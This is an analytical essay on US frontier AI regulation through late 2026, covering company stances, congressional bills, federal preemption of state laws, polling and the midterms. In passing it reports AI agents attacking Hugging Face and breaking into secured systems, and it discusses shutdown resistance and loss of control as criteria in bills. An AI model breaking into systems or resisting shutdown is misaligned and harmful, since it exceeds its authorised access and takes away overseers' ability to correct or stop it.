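OpenAI has asked for federal regulation since 2023 but has changed its mind about how strict it should be. That May, Altman asked the Senate for an agency that could grant and revoke licences. Nine days later, he warned that OpenAI would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's planned AI law, according to Brookings. The EU's industry commissioner called this blackmail. Altman replied that the details mattered, which is fair, since a company can want one kind of licence and object to another.

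By 2024 OpenAI was asking for much less regulation. In its letter against SB 1047, it argued that only federal agencies had the expertise to deal with biological and nuclear weapons, and that states would compete with them for the few qualified people. The federal bills it supported would have given the government's AI Safety Institute a firmer legal basis and funded research and education, but none required a licence. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

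In September 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. This is closer to Altman's 2023 support for licensing, though mandatory rules needn't include a licence. The company has consistently preferred federal to state law. But until Congress passes a law, a company that opposes strict state laws and supports a federal one faces few binding rules.

Anthropic moved more steadily towards stricter regulation. In a July 2024 letter, it asked California to replace "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with a deterrence model, in which companies choose their own precautions and are held responsible for the results. Legislators accepted many of its amendments. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". It liked the requirement that companies publish safety plans and tell the truth about them, but still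 worried that the attorney general could go to court before any harm had occurred.

In the same letter, Anthropic predicted that detailed rules like those for aircraft and cars might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once people knew which precautions worked. Just under two years later, Amodei called for binding regulation modeled on aviation rules. Anthropic's draft federal bill would also let courts issue orders before harm occurs, a power that had worried the company in 2024. The change fits the prediction, except that the science of testing has matured less than Anthropic hoped. The company seems to have changed its mind mainly because the danger grew faster than expected.

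In their August 2024 letters, sent on the same day, OpenAI wanted California to leave regulation of frontier models to the federal government. Anthropic agreed that national security might in theory be a federal matter, but was concerned that Congress "simply will not" act in time. As Anthropic feared, Congress still hasn't passed a law on frontier developers' safety.

Meta opposed SB 1047 more strongly than most. In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, its deputy privacy chief, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill would make AI less safe, endanger the open models that small businesses rely on, and depend on "standards that do not exist". The final bill partly addressed the concern about open models by requiring a shutdown capability only for models still under the developer's control. Meta later called SB 53 a positive step, but in 2025 it set up political funds to support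 state candidates who favoured light regulation.

Google also sent Wiener a letter of concern, according to ThePrint. In March 2025, Google asked the White House for a federal law that would override state rules on frontier models. In 2026, Google and Meta signed the White House accord, which commits them to audits but leaves them free to oppose any law requiring the same audits.

Nvidia mostly sells chips to frontier developers, so laws on frontier models would affect it mainly through its customers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt and that he preferred a single federal standard. The company has lobbied harder against limits on chip sales to China. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026, while Congress debated stricter export rules, Nvidia announced new checks on where its chips end up.

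### The proposals in Congress

Two of the federal proposals come from the same project by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. On 4 June 2026 they published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which also dealt with AI's effects on workers, and on 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, according to Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the FRONTIER Act to June, perhaps because the draft came out then.

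The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It used California's definition of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act, which again sets a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, would add more levels of regulation. Large developers would have to publish a framework, and the very largest would also have to hire federally licensed organisations to assess them continually. A Commerce Department official would write the detailed rules and could adjust the thresholds.

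The table compares these two texts with five other proposals.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | When it would act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | Mostly companies whose products affect children, creators or electricity prices | Varies by subject | Recommendations to Congress |
| Great American AI Act, June | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Before harm | Discussion draft |
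| FRONTIER Act, July | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | Before harm, with incident reports and emergency orders | Introduced in the House; Trahan is revising it |
| Warner's framework, July | Developers whose models the government would test | Before harm | Framework |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | All developers of advanced AI | Before harm | Introduced in both houses |
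| Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, October | Every "AI company", a term it doesn't define | Before harm, with separation orders for abuse of market power | Framework, not yet a bill |
| Cantwell's framework | Developers that have a serious safety or security incident | After the incident, whether or not it hurt anyone | Framework |

The White House framework contains little about frontier risks. In it, the administration asked Congress to protect children, keep electricity prices down, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

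The Sanders and Casar bill is the only one in the table that would limit progress across the whole industry. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Companies that usually resist new agencies would have a strong reason to want this one set up quickly. But an opponent of AI in Congress could prolong the pause just by holding up the agency's budget.

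Which models the bill covers depends largely on its definition of superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running despite a person's attempt to shut the model down. If meeting one criterion were enough, some 2026 models would arguably qualify already, since OpenAI's agents broke into secured systems in July. If a model had to meet all of them, a company could release one that met every criterion except resisting shutdown.

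Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework comes closest to regulating firm by firm. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, renewed every ten years. A new authority would decide whether smaller companies could operate. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and inspectors could order a shutdown directly.

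Jayapal models her proposal on national bank charters, but an agency grants those to banks that meet published conditions, without a vote in Congress. If members of Congress voted separately on OpenAI and Anthropic, each company would have to please them on every other subject too, and a rival could lobby against its charter. It would be safer to let an agency decide for large companies as well as small ones. Her framework also goes well beyond safety. For example, it would bar a company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them, which would force Google to split up.

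Senator Mark Warner would have the government's standards institute lead a process to test and verify models, and would prohibit software designed to bypass their safety controls. Senator Maria Cantwell would require developers to report incidents promptly, including any loss of control over AI agents and unsafe attempts to have AI improve itself. Both senators' proposals would fit easily into the FRONTIER Act.

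Some politicians who opposed SB 1047 now want stricter rules. Representative Ro Khanna co-sponsors the superintelligence ban and plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards. Representative Scott Peters sponsors the FRONTIER Act. Their positions may be consistent, because a common objection to SB 1047 was that Congress should regulate frontier AI. But the FRONTIER Act would allow an emergency order before any harm, which is a stronger power than SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general.

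Every bill that Congress hasn't passed lapses when the new Congress begins in January. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them, so the versions in the table are mostly useful as drafts.

### Should federal law override state law?

The question of whether federal law should override state AI laws has probably hindered federal AI legislation more than any proposed safety duty. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a law overriding many of them.

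The Great American AI Act proposed a narrower version that would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but still let them regulate how people use the models. A document from Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards instead.

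Brad Carson, the president of ARI, called this a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state law into a ceiling. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but also rejected preemption. Industry and labour groups had their own objections, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

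Trahan has since moved towards the critics. Her revised FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. The bill would also require disclosures and audits for AI that helps build its successors. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

A developer with $600 million in revenue would need a yearly audit in Illinois but would fall below the top level of the FRONTIER Act. If the federal law replaced state frontier laws completely, nobody outside the company would have to audit it. Under Trahan's revision, Illinois could keep its audit because it is stricter than the federal requirement. For a developer with $60 billion in revenue, the choice between full replacement and Trahan's revision would matter less, because the federal law would require an outside assessment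 either way.

The main argument for preemption is that fifty different laws would be expensive to follow and might conflict. So far the three frontier laws are very similar, and a company that meets New York's deadline for reporting incidents normally meets California's longer one too. The argument would be stronger if one state required something another prohibited, or if many states each required their own audit of the same model.

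States can also act while Congress argues, and legislators can learn from several experiments at once. But a state can't easily judge intelligence about foreign weapons programmes, and a mistake in California affects customers in Ohio who can't vote there. A federal law that overrides only weaker state laws would keep a national minimum but solve neither problem. If preemption expires after three years, states regain their powers without having to win a vote in Congress, which helps if the federal law fails.

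### What the polls asked

In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", AP reports. AP-NORC usually surveys a panel of adults recruited at random, so its results are more trustworthy than those of most online polls. The figure measures unease, not support for a particular policy. Somebody who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a joint limit on all developers, stricter tests or just fewer data centres nearby.

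Polls taken before the incidents showed support for regulation. The Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults in August 2024 whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. About 58 percent said not far enough and 21 percent said too far. In a spring 2025 Gallup poll of 3,128 adults, four in five preferred keeping rules for safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, to developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules.

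Support for a law depends heavily on how the pollster describes it. In late August 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked Californians about SB 1047, describing it as a law that would require companies to test advanced AI and make them liable for catastrophes if they hadn't taken "appropriate precautions". About 70 percent supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, asked about a new state agency that could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. 28 percent supported that and 46 percent opposed it.

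The 42-point gap comes mostly from wording, since both groups asked Californians about the same bill in the same season. The Chamber's question was more misleading, because very few small start-ups spend $100 million training a model. But the institute didn't mention any costs in its question. It also combined testing before harm and liability after harm, so respondents who wanted only one couldn't say so.

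Pollsters seldom ask people to choose between a rule for the whole industry and an order to one company. Suppose 70 percent of people support safety tests for every developer and 60 percent support stopping a single company whose model has escaped. Between 30 and 60 percent then support both, and the poll doesn't show which of the two those people would choose if they could have only one. Pollsters would learn more by describing a specific incident and asking whether the government should stop the company responsible, stop every company with a similar model, or let all of them continue while it investigates. They could also tell half of the respondents about a drawback, such as losing a service they use at work.

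### After the midterm elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Scott Wiener won the seat that Pelosi is leaving, which covers most of San Francisco. He wants federal safety standards with independent checks, fines for companies that break them and protection for whistleblowers.

In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Lau and colleagues think voters gave legislators a mandate to deal with AI. That may be right, but the question combined AI with data centres, so a voter worried about electricity bills would have given the same answer as one worried about runaway AI. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so many of them may have cared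 more about local construction than about AI models.

The Democrats' new majorities are too small to pass most laws without Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 67 senators and, with every seat filled, 290 representatives to override him, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Trump has resisted almost anything that might slow the industry down. Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, suggests that Democrats try to fit their proposals to the White House framework of March, though he thinks they would struggle to do that and still satisfy their own voters.

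Republicans and most of the large companies want one national standard, and Democrats want binding safety duties, so the obvious compromise is to preempt state laws in exchange for those duties. Trahan's revision gives Republicans and the companies less of what they want, which makes the bill better in the safety groups' view but harder to get signed. The incidents have made some Republicans more willing to talk. Members of both parties have formed a House caucus on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members and plans to help write bills and brief Congress when an AI system goes wrong.

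Democrats haven't decided who would write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, but some of the incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because it would take over part of their work. Irreplaceable, an outside group that wants to halt all frontier AI development, has already started a campaign modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director argues that a pause would give Congress time to write a good law.

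The states will probably act first. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and now hold 30 of the 50 governorships. They also won the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas. If several of those states copy Illinois, companies will have more reason to accept strict federal duties in exchange for a single national law, but the states will have more to lose by agreeing to one.
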